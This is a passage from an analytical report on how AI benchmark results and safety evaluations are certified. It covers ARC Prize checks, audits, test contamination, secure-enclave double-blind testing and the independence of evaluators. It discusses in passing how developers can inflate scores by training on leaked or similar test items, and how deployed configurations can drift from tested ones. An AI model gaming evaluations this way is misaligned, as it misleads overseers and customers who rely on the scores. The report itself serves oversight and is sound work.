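If ARC Prize suspects that somebody has manipulated a result, it investigates. Its board hears from the academics and then recommends what to do. The foundation can remove the score, announce that it was invalid and bar the offender from future tests, permanently if necessary.

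Training can give a model an advantage even when the test items are hidden. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's code for colours, such as 3 for green, while solving older ARC tasks, although the prompt contained neither the code nor the benchmark's name. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles for training without seeing the hidden ones. After such training, the certified score is still accurate for the hidden items, but it is weaker evidence that the model can handle an unfamiliar kind of problem.

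### A check that honest systems often fail

ARC Prize accepts a new score from an independent builder only if the system's results on the public and semi-private sets are in "good agreement". For ARC-AGI-2, this means a difference of at most 3 percentage points. A system that does much better on the public tasks may have adapted to them.

A tolerance of 3 points is narrow for sets of this size. Suppose each set has 120 tasks and an honest system has a 50% chance of solving any one of them, independently of the others. The difference between its two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5/120) = 0.065, or 6.5 points. This is more than twice the tolerance, and by a normal approximation the system has only about a 36% chance of passing.

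The chance is higher if the two sets contain the same mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose the system solves half of the tasks in each set 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its average score is still 50%, but the standard error of the difference falls to 3.9 points, and the system passes about 56% of the time. ARC Prize says it has calibrated the ARC-AGI-2 sets closely, so the real chance is probably above 36%. The chance also rises with the score. A system that solves each task 95% of the time would pass about 71% of the time even without matched difficulty.

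Suppose a system has adapted to the public tasks, and its true score is 60% on them and 50% on the hidden ones. Under the original assumptions, it would fail about 88% of the time, compared with 64% for the honest system, so failing is only weak evidence of overfitting. For 95% of honest systems to pass, ARC Prize would need a tolerance of almost 13 points, but then most systems with a 10-point advantage on the public tasks would pass too. With 120 tasks in each set, no tolerance separates the two kinds of system well.

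This protection matters less for the hidden score than for the public one, because practice on specific public tasks mainly inflates the public score. Publishing the semi-private result and the gap between the two scores, with margins for both, would give readers more information than accepting or rejecting the submission. Agreement between the scores can also be misleading, because a system could memorise both sets and pass easily if the hidden tasks leaked.

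The tolerances on the other benchmarks are wider, at 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The public ARC-AGI-1 tasks are easier than the hidden ones, so ARC Prize expects a gap between public and hidden scores and treats a shrinking gap as a possible sign that the hidden set has leaked.

### When participants run the test themselves

A certifier can also check results that participants produce themselves. The industry consortium MLCommons does this for MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train or run AI models. Companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the results with logs and code. Before publication, the other participants, many of them competitors, examine the submissions and can object. In the main category for running models, every company must use an equivalent model and reach a set accuracy, so none can gain speed by letting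 accuracy fall below that level.

Competitors are motivated reviewers and know the common shortcuts, but they may be less eager to challenge one that all of them use. Peer review also depends on evidence that participants can share, so it suits a speed test with a public dataset better than a test of dangerous skills, where the items and the model's answers may both be secret.

MLPerf's rules for running models add audits of selected submissions, some of which the organisers choose at random. Random audits give every participant a reason to be honest, but they catch little unless they cover a large share of submissions. For example, if five submissions contain inflated scores, each has an independent 2% chance of being rerun, and a rerun always exposes the inflation, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%.

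| Share rerun at random | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|
| 2% | 10% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 13% | 50% |
| 37% | 90% |

These figures are optimistic, because a rerun does not always expose a small exaggeration. On a test with a standard error of several points, an honest score may also fall by 5 points when the test is rerun. Audits work better when the certifier reruns suspicious results as well as randomly chosen ones. If reviewers' objections raised the chance of a rerun to 10% for each of the five inflated scores, the certifier would have a 41% chance of catching at least one.

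Penalties can compensate for a low rate of audits. If cheating is worth $1 million to a company and has a 2% chance of being discovered, the company profits on average unless the penalty exceeds $49 million. Losing access to a respected benchmark may cost a large developer that much, but a small company that needs one good number for its next round of funding has less to lose. ARC Prize avoids the problem for its certified scores by running every test itself, so it can test only some of the models people propose.

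### One model with two certified scores

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Certificates for both scores can be correct, but neither supports the unqualified claim that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

The choice of harness can also change which model ranks first. Faisal gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 81.2% with the standard harness, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gave it 79% in November. Either figure puts Fable ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's overview table reverses the order, listing Fable at 97.72%, evidently with an adapter, and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%.

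ARC Prize did not always report both conditions. According to The Decoder, when OpenAI complained in July about GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, ARC Prize said that fair comparison required a standard setup without provider-specific settings. By Astra's launch in September, ARC Prize was running both harnesses.

That change is consistent with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. The guidance advises evaluators to score every model's output in the same way. How far they should standardise the prompts and settings that produce the output depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Identical settings suit some comparisons, but finding out what a model can do may require settings chosen for that model. ARC Prize's two harnesses use different settings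 but the same scoring.

Readers of the overview table could easily repeat the mistake that spread at Astra's launch, because the ARC-AGI-3 column lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% from the standard harness alongside GPT-6.2's 100.00% from an adapter.

A certified score may also depend on a harness built by a company other than the model's developer. Poetiq, a startup, built software that makes Google's Gemini 3 Pro revise its answers repeatedly. Chollet and colleagues verified that it raised the model's ARC-AGI-2 score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. ARC Prize put such systems in a separate category. The 54% is a result for Poetiq's software and Google's model together, so a customer who buys only the model should expect something closer to 31%.

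### When the model changes after the test

Suppose a certifier tests a model in March, and in April the developer quietly replaces it with a compressed version that is cheaper to run but has the same name. The certificate is still correct about the model tested in March, but a customer who relies on it in May is using a different model.

A certified result can stop applying to a deployed system even if the model's weights don't change. Brundage and colleagues list many other parts of the system that affect its behaviour, including hidden instructions, safety filters, tools, memory and the rules that route requests to different models. They call the resulting mismatch between the tested and deployed systems configuration drift. A developer might relax one filter without intending to mislead anyone and still invalidate a finding that the system refuses dangerous requests.

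A certificate can name the exact build it covers and the conditions under which its result applies. For a model with downloadable weights, the certifier can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the files that almost certainly changes if anyone alters them. Customers can then check that their copy matches the certified build. They cannot do this with a model that runs on the developer's servers, so the certifier needs the developer's promise that the service runs that build, or some way to test the service again.

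Repeating the benchmark can easily miss a real change. Suppose a model scored 80% on 120 items in March, and its true score has since fallen to 70%. The difference between the two measured scores has a standard error of about 5.5 points. If the certifier raises an alarm only when the scores differ by more than two standard errors, or 11 points, it will miss this 10-point drop more often than not. With 480 items, the same two-standard-error rule would detect the drop about 95% of the time. Comparing the answers item by item would also help. But each repetition exposes the hidden items to the provider again, which may be too great a risk for a certifier with a small set.

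Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors learn to recognise a model by statistical signatures in its output, so they can confirm that the public service still uses the model they examined. They also want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Under the same rule, a certified score would change from current to historical as soon as the developer replaced the build. The old score would remain available for studying how models developed, but it would not count as evidence about the product now on sale.

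### What a conclusion assumes

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of developers. Brundage works at AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing. Each level is easiest to understand as a list of what a reader must assume before accepting the auditor's conclusion.

| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the reader has to assume | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
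| AAL-1 | One system for a few weeks, mainly from outside, with some internal information | The company's statements are true | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Systems, internal documents and staff over several months | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | All models and activities, with monitoring over several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
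| AAL-4 | Everything down to the computer hardware, continuously | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers or a way to break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing through the API produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion could be true even if a more skilled tester would have found the ability, or if the company had a more dangerous model that it never mentioned. At AAL-2, the auditor could reproduce some of the company's own tests and check that it followed its release rules, but might still miss an undisclosed training run. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged the two higher levels not yet feasible.

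A reader's confidence in a certified result depends on the assumptions behind it. Suppose an auditor's conclusion is right 95% of the time if the company has told the truth and 50% of the time if it has not. A reader who is 80% sure of the company's honesty should be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 86% confident in the conclusion. More testing under the same assumption could raise this to at most 90%. Checking the company's statements directly would do more, because it addresses the larger source of doubt. A higher level therefore requires more access, not just more tests.

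The same reading applies to a benchmark certificate. ARC Prize's semi-private scores depend on providers keeping their promise not to retain the tasks, and its tests of unreleased models depend on the public later receiving the same model. Most customers can accept both assumptions. A government that relied on a certificate to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release would want stronger evidence, because a developer would gain much more by deceiving the tester.

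### Pass marks and full scores

A buyer or regulator must often decide yes or no, so a certifier may be tempted to publish only a pass or a fail. This requires what testing laboratories call a decision rule, which specifies how to account for uncertainty near the pass mark.

Suppose the pass mark is 70 and the test has a standard error of 4 points. If the certifier passes every system that scores at least 70, a system with a true score of 68 will pass 31% of the time. Requiring a test score of at least 76.6 would cut this to under 2%, but a system with a true score of 72, which deserves to pass, would pass only about 12% of the time. The certifier has to decide which mistake is worse, and a reader who sees only "pass" cannot tell what it decided.

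Publishing the score and its margin lets readers apply their own standards. A hospital may need a higher score than a video game company. Readers can also see small improvements that a pass mark would hide. Raza and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which evaluators convert each measurement into a band from 0 to 4 but keep the original figure.

Certifiers sometimes have good reasons to reveal less. A detailed score on a weapons-related test might help someone choose a model for misuse, and detailed feedback on a hidden test makes it easier to train for that test. But a certifier may also have a financial reason to be vague. The economist Alessandro Lizzeri analysed this incentive in 1999, using a model in which a profit-seeking certifier has no competitors, measures quality perfectly and chooses both its fee and how much to reveal.

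Suppose, as in the earlier examples of disclosure, that sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers pay what they expect the quality to be. If the certifier reveals each seller's exact quality, its most profitable fee is 25. Sellers above 50 pay it, and buyers value the uncertified sellers below 50 at their average of 25. A seller at exactly 50 is indifferent because it keeps 25 either way, since certification brings a price of 50 minus the fee of 25. Half of the sellers pay, so the certifier earns an average of 12.5 per seller.

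Now suppose the certifier gives the same badge to every seller above 1 and reveals nothing else. Buyers value a badge holder at 50.5, the average of everyone above 1, and a seller without the badge at 0.5. The badge is worth 50, so the certifier can charge that much, and almost every seller will pay to avoid looking like one of the worst. The certifier now earns 49.5 per seller, nearly four times as much, and buyers learn almost nothing.

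Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, so his model does not predict that every certifier will sell uninformative certificates. ARC Prize depends on donations and publishes full scores, and its reputation would suffer if nearly every model received the same mark. A company that charged developers for a safety seal and had no rivals would have a stronger incentive to disclose little, especially if a law required the seal. Buyers could protect themselves by asking how many applicants fail and insisting on seeing the measurements behind each pass.

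## Keeping the test and the model secret from each other's owners

A certifier can hide its test items from the public, but it still has to show them to the model. Most leading models run only on servers that their developers or cloud partners control, where the items arrive as readable text that somebody could store. The certifier could run the model on its own computers instead, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights, and anyone who copied them would have the model.

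### How a leaked test inflates a score

Contamination occurs when test items or their answers get into a model's training data, so that part of the model's score reflects memory instead of ability. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, give the example of GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of the 31 models they tested.

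Suppose a fifth of the items have leaked, and a model answers all of those correctly. If it can solve 60% of the others, it will score 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 60 = 68%. A model that can solve 90% of the others will score 92%. The leak adds 8 points to the weaker model's score and only 2 to the stronger one's, so it narrows the gap between them from 30 points to 24.

A leak does not always lead to contamination, because a developer may store the items and never train on them. But contamination can happen by accident, for instance if a log of old requests ends up in a training set. Truong and colleagues consider the danger greater than in exams for people, because an API receives the full text of every question, while a student remembers little of a test afterwards.

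### Four ways to protect the items

Each of the main remedies requires the reader to trust something different.

| Remedy | What the reader has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with zero data retention | The developer really deletes the items | Outsiders cannot check |
| Replacing the items regularly | The items change faster than they leak | New items are expensive, and old and new scores are hard to compare |
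| Running the model on the certifier's machines | The developer supplied the right model | Developers rarely hand over weights |
| Secure enclave | The chip maker and the cloud provider do not collude, and the approved code does not leak | Both sides have to review code and agree on a complex setup |

Zero data retention means that a provider does not store prompts or outputs after answering. ARC Prize requires this from every provider it tests, but acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time. Its results table lists ARC-AGI-2 scores for 38 entries from 14 companies, all with release dates between 9 June and 20 November 2026. If each entry exposed the tasks to an independent 1% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in those months would be 1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 32%.

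ARC Prize therefore also releases a new version of its benchmark about once a year. This takes a lot of work. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues had between 2 and 10 people attempt each task, and at least two had to solve it. A new version also interrupts the record of progress, since scores on ARC-AGI-3 and ARC-AGI-2 are not on the same scale.

A certifier can run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, so the developer never sees the test items. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly tests vendors' face recognition systems on data it keeps from them. This is much harder to arrange for proprietary AI models. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark.

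### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A certifier can rely on zero data retention only as long as the developer offers it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and began storing the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers who previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a prompt to try to get past the safeguards. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored text, but a small group of reviewers can if automated systems flag it.

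ARC Prize declined to expose its hidden tasks on these terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could run the test without handing over the questions. Other evaluators also withheld private prompts.

Storing the tasks for 30 days would not by itself have contaminated a model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* states that the company has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. But ARC Prize would have had to rely on that statement to protect tasks it uses to compare every developer, and to exempt Anthropic from a condition it sets for everyone else. ARC Prize's refusal was reasonable, though for a while it left the public without a verified score for one of the strongest models.

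Terms like these are a bigger problem for tests of dangerous skills, because a certifier's most sensitive items would get the least protection. A safety filter should flag a prompt about building a weapon but is unlikely to flag a puzzle about coloured grids. Anthropic's reviewers may read flagged prompts, and the company may keep them for longer than 30 days.

ARC Prize eventually published a table that lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, with no score on ARC-AGI-3. These are probably semi-private results, since ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) uses that label for a figure that also appears in the table. The table does not show when ARC Prize ran the tests or what data terms applied.

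Anthropic had meanwhile relaxed its data retention policy. In September it announced a system that would let business customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, and it offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 until the system was ready. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the temporary offer to customers' internal business applications and does not mention evaluators, so ARC Prize may have had separate terms. Certificates should state such terms, because a leak during one test can distort every later score on the same items.

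### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave replaces some of these promises with hardware. It is a processor, or a protected part of one, that encrypts everything it holds in memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

Users can also check which software an enclave is running. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine chip. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software being loaded, then signs the list of hashes to produce an attestation. A user compares the hashes with the expected ones and sends data only if all of them match. The user also supplies a random number that the attestation must include, so nobody can reuse an old attestation.

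A matching hash identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless. To show that, somebody has to read the source code, build the software from it and get the same hash. If anyone can repeat the build, one honest person who gets a different hash can expose a substituted program.

Two parties who do not trust each other can use an enclave to compute something together. In a classic example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Both read a short program that compares two numbers, confirm that the enclave is running it, and enter their bank balances. The enclave reports who has more and then deletes the figures.

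AI evaluations are harder because the code may be secret too. The developer's software for running the model can contain trade secrets, and so can the evaluator's scoring method. Trask and colleagues propose that each side show the other most of its code and black out the rest. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out of the enclave, such as adding two arrays of numbers.

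### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google had tried this approach on a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They describe the model as "frontier class", though Google had released the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash two weeks before the announcement. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

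Both evaluators used PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined that manages the exchange of code and data. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* mentions an earlier trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. That trial involved no secrets, because it used the public model GPT-2 and a few rows of a public biology dataset.

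Trask and colleagues, whose technical report includes co-authors from all the organisations in the pilot, set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the prompts and the evaluation code.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud service and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
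3. Each side requests an attestation and checks the enclave's software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, they exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to develop against.
5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, with parts blacked out if necessary.
6. Each side reviews the other's visible code, along with confirmation that the hidden parts use only approved operations.
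7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

The pilot ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that also encrypted its memory. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's responses, which its staff graded. According to OpenMined, Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

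Step 6 was incomplete. Gemini's software depends on Google's own components, and replacing them with open-source ones would have taken too much engineering work. The evaluators therefore could not inspect all of the code or restrict it to approved operations. AVERI knew this and accepted the setup.

Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer, from whom the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts. An enclave normally protects its users on the assumption that the cloud provider will not collude with the chip maker. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the exact builds without private signing keys. The pilot fell short of the design that Trask and colleagues recommend, in which each participant checks the attestation independently.

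Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, and the setup protected them better than an ordinary API call, which would have sent them to Google in plain text. But AVERI still had to place considerable trust in Google. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would have separated the model's owner from the enclave's host, although Google would then have had to send its encrypted weights to a competitor's data centre.

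Larger models will also be harder to test this way. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need 1,000 gigabytes, or 13 such chips, for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters of chips. They put the computing overhead of an enclave below 5%, and say the main bottleneck is legal agreements and code review.

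### What the attestation leaves open

Even a perfect attestation would cover only the weights and code inside the enclave, so the public service could still be configured differently from the tested system. For example, Fable 5's safety filters refused some questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when Opus answered the refused questions, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. An enclave test of Fable's weights alone might have matched neither figure. If a developer also ran its public service in enclaves, customers could compare the service's hashes with those of the tested system.

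An attestation also cannot show that the prompts measure safety. MLCommons warns that the prompts in AILuminate, its safety benchmark, are not real user requests, because experts wrote them to be clear-cut and easy to assess. A good result means only that the test found no critical weaknesses.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* says that the official test uses a group of AI models to assess the responses, whereas AVERI's staff assessed them in the pilot. To rely on the staff's verdicts, a reader would need to know how consistently they applied the criteria. The technical report does not cover this and gives no scores, so the pilot demonstrated a method but produced no published certified result.

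### The cost of hidden items

Outsiders cannot check hidden test items for mistakes. Epoch AI had been publishing FrontierMath scores for more than a year before it reported the faulty problems. Outsiders also cannot replicate a result on hidden items without the certifier's help, or tell whether a certifier that sells services to developers has chosen items that favour its clients.

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including the questions, answer key and scoring thresholds. They would make its design public, which covers what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their main precedent is the SAT, a US college admissions test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Few AI benchmarks have comparable evidence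 that their scores predict anything outside the test.

Hiding the test's content can also improve developers' incentives. Truong and colleagues draw on economic models in which people spread their effort over more skills when they do not know exactly how a test will reward them. However, developers can still train on similar tasks once the format is public.

Claude Opus 5 may be an example, because Anthropic developed it after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. It scored 30.2% on that benchmark, compared with about 20% for Anthropic's Fable-class models. But it was statistically tied with Fable 5 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results did not rule out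 a broader improvement in reasoning. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had also improved across Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Results from two benchmarks are not enough to determine the cause, but a second private test in a different format can help check whether a gain is general.

Publishing a test's design does not reveal wrong answers in its hidden key, so the certifier can have an outside expert check a random sample in confidence. If 5% of the answers in a large set were wrong, a sample of 60 would include at least one wrong answer about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The certifier can also release items when it retires them, so that everyone can look for errors. If it published a hash of the whole set before the first test, anyone could then confirm that it had not altered the items since.

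## What makes a certifier independent, and who checks it

Outsiders cannot check hidden test items for favouritism, so they need to know what the certifier stands to gain or lose from a result. Certifiers are often called "independent" only because they are separate organisations, which does not show whether they have a stake in the result. It is more useful to ask who pays the certifier, who chooses it, who controls what it can examine, who decides what it can publish, and what its staff stand to gain. The same questions apply to outside evaluators who write risk assessments instead of issuing scores, and most of the recent evidence comes from such evaluators.

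### Five ways to lose independence

A body can do well on four of these questions and still fail the other. The table gives an invented example for each.

| Question | An evaluator that fails only on this question |
|---|---|
| Who pays? | A regulator assigns the evaluator and guarantees access and publication, but the developer pays the fee and can withhold the last instalment |
| Who chooses? | A public fund pays a fixed fee, but the developer picks from a list of 20 firms and avoids the strict ones |
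| Who controls access? | A foundation funds the work, but the developer shows the evaluator only its public models and not the riskier one its staff use |
| Who decides what to publish? | A government laboratory tests whatever it wants, but the developer can delete evidence from the report |
| What do the staff stand to gain? | The organisation has no ties to the developer, but its lead tester is negotiating a job there |

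Payment, selection, access and publication mainly concern control. A tester who hopes for a job may be under nobody's control but still care about the outcome. In ISO/IEC vocabulary, such a tester is independent but not impartial.

A developer's control over publication can alone make a favourable report much weaker evidence. Suppose 30% of models have a serious flaw, and an evaluator reports a flaw in 80% of the flawed models and, by mistake, in 10% of the sound ones. If every report is published in full, a model with a clean report has a 9% chance of being flawed (0.06/0.69). If the developer redacts half of the adverse findings and the redacted reports look clean, that chance rises to 21% (0.18/0.845), even though the evaluator worked just as well. Allowing the evaluator to say that a redaction affected its conclusions would remove most of this problem, because readers could then tell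 redacted reports from clean ones.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment and selection comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report the results. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the client.

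The researchers took 473 plants and randomly selected 233 for a reformed system. The other 240 carried on as before. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers, not the plants, chose the auditor for each plant, at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technical staff visited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
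- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, which is mostly dust and soot. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%, so the auditors reported at most about one violation in eight. Their readings also clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors wrote down whatever number the plant needed to pass.

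Auditors under the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each auditor's reports across the two, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than better auditors. The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

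The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together. A government that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement, since an auditor with no fear of a back-check could still save money by inventing the readings.

### What carries over to AI

The pressure to please a client is probably greater in AI, because there are so few clients. Suppose an evaluator earns $6 million a year, and a harsh report on a client raises the chance of losing that client from 10% to 50%. If the evaluator has 50 clients that pay equal fees, the report costs it an expected $48,000 a year, or 0.8% of its revenue. If it has three, the expected loss is $800,000, or 13%. A central pool that pays fixed fees would remove this loss, as long as the client has no say over the pool.

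Random assignment is harder when there are few evaluators. Suppose only four organisations have the skills for a particular assessment, and each has an independent 50% chance of a disqualifying tie to the developer. There is then a 31% chance that at most one is eligible, which makes a random choice impossible. Moving evaluators between companies also creates a confidentiality risk. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an evaluator that reviews several companies could inadvertently carry what it learned at one to its competitors.

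Back-checks suit benchmarks well because a second laboratory can rerun a random share of the tests, just as a second engineer in Gujarat could measure the same chimney. They are less useful for broad judgements about risk. If one team concludes that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer, a second team needs the same internal access to check that conclusion, and a disagreement would not show which team was wrong.

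The Gujarat regulator also had legal power over the plants. Most AI developers admit outside evaluators voluntarily and can turn away one they dislike.

### The conditions evaluators ask for

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that assess AI, published AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must have enough technical access to assess the properties it is testing, and must disclose conflicts of interest, including any equity stake held by the developer's competitors. The standard relies heavily on disclosure, so readers must decide how much a conflict matters.

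The group's open letter of 18 September 2026, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is more demanding. It concerns embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company, and asks for at least five things:

- AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them or make their pay depend on the findings.
- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report their disagreements.
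- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. Companies may redact only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding should continue after such conclusions.
- Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

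More than 100 people signed the letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Several signatories lead organisations that would do this work, such as AVERI and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. The letter therefore partly sets out the terms they want for themselves, though those terms may still be reasonable.

An announcement on the same day shows why the condition about other business is important. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator and said that both firms expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture may do excellent work, but a harsh evaluation could damage its other business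 with Anthropic. Anthropic also pays for the work directly, though it acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better and said that neither was available yet.

### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman considers AEF-1 full of loopholes. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) notes that the AEF-1 checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or who expects a job offer from it next month, can truthfully answer no. Conflict-of-interest rules in science usually cover the past several years, and the journal *PNAS*, for example, asks about the previous 48 months.

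METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. One evaluator on its assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No". Another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI when they worked on a report evaluating the company, and the report's checklist does not mention that recent employment.

METR can partly answer the first example, because it disclosed the job talks itself, in the section Bak-Coleman uses as his source. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose relevant conflicts in general, which can cover cases that the specific questions miss. But general rules depend on people recognising their own conflicts, as the second example suggests. The Forum could fix the employment question by adding a period of several years and a line about job negotiations. This would not shrink the small pool of qualified evaluators, as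 long as those with such ties had to disclose them and were not automatically excluded.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under evaluation but not by its competitors. He points to Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI chose it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it but does not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A competitor that invests in an assessor would gain from a harsh report, so its influence could be the opposite of a client's. The September letter covers this case better, because it rules out ownership or governance by any leading AI company.

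The most difficult objection to answer concerns future access. An evaluator that wants to return next year has a reason to avoid offending the developer this year, even if no money changes hands, and disclosing this incentive does not remove it. The letter asks companies not to retaliate and mentions lawsuits and funding, but it does not guarantee evaluators further access. Removing the incentive would require someone other than the developer to decide which evaluators return.

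An earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), maps the wider network around these organisations, in which wealthy investors in AI companies fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman anticipates the objection that some donors have put their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. He answers that the public has to trust the structure, whatever the individuals intend. METR's policy applies a similar test of whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

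That test is sound, but people who understand the most advanced models have often worked at the companies that build them. Excluding all of them would leave evaluators who are independent but less able to spot what a developer has left out. An organisation's record of unfavourable findings is better evidence of its independence than its staff's career histories.

### METR at Anthropic

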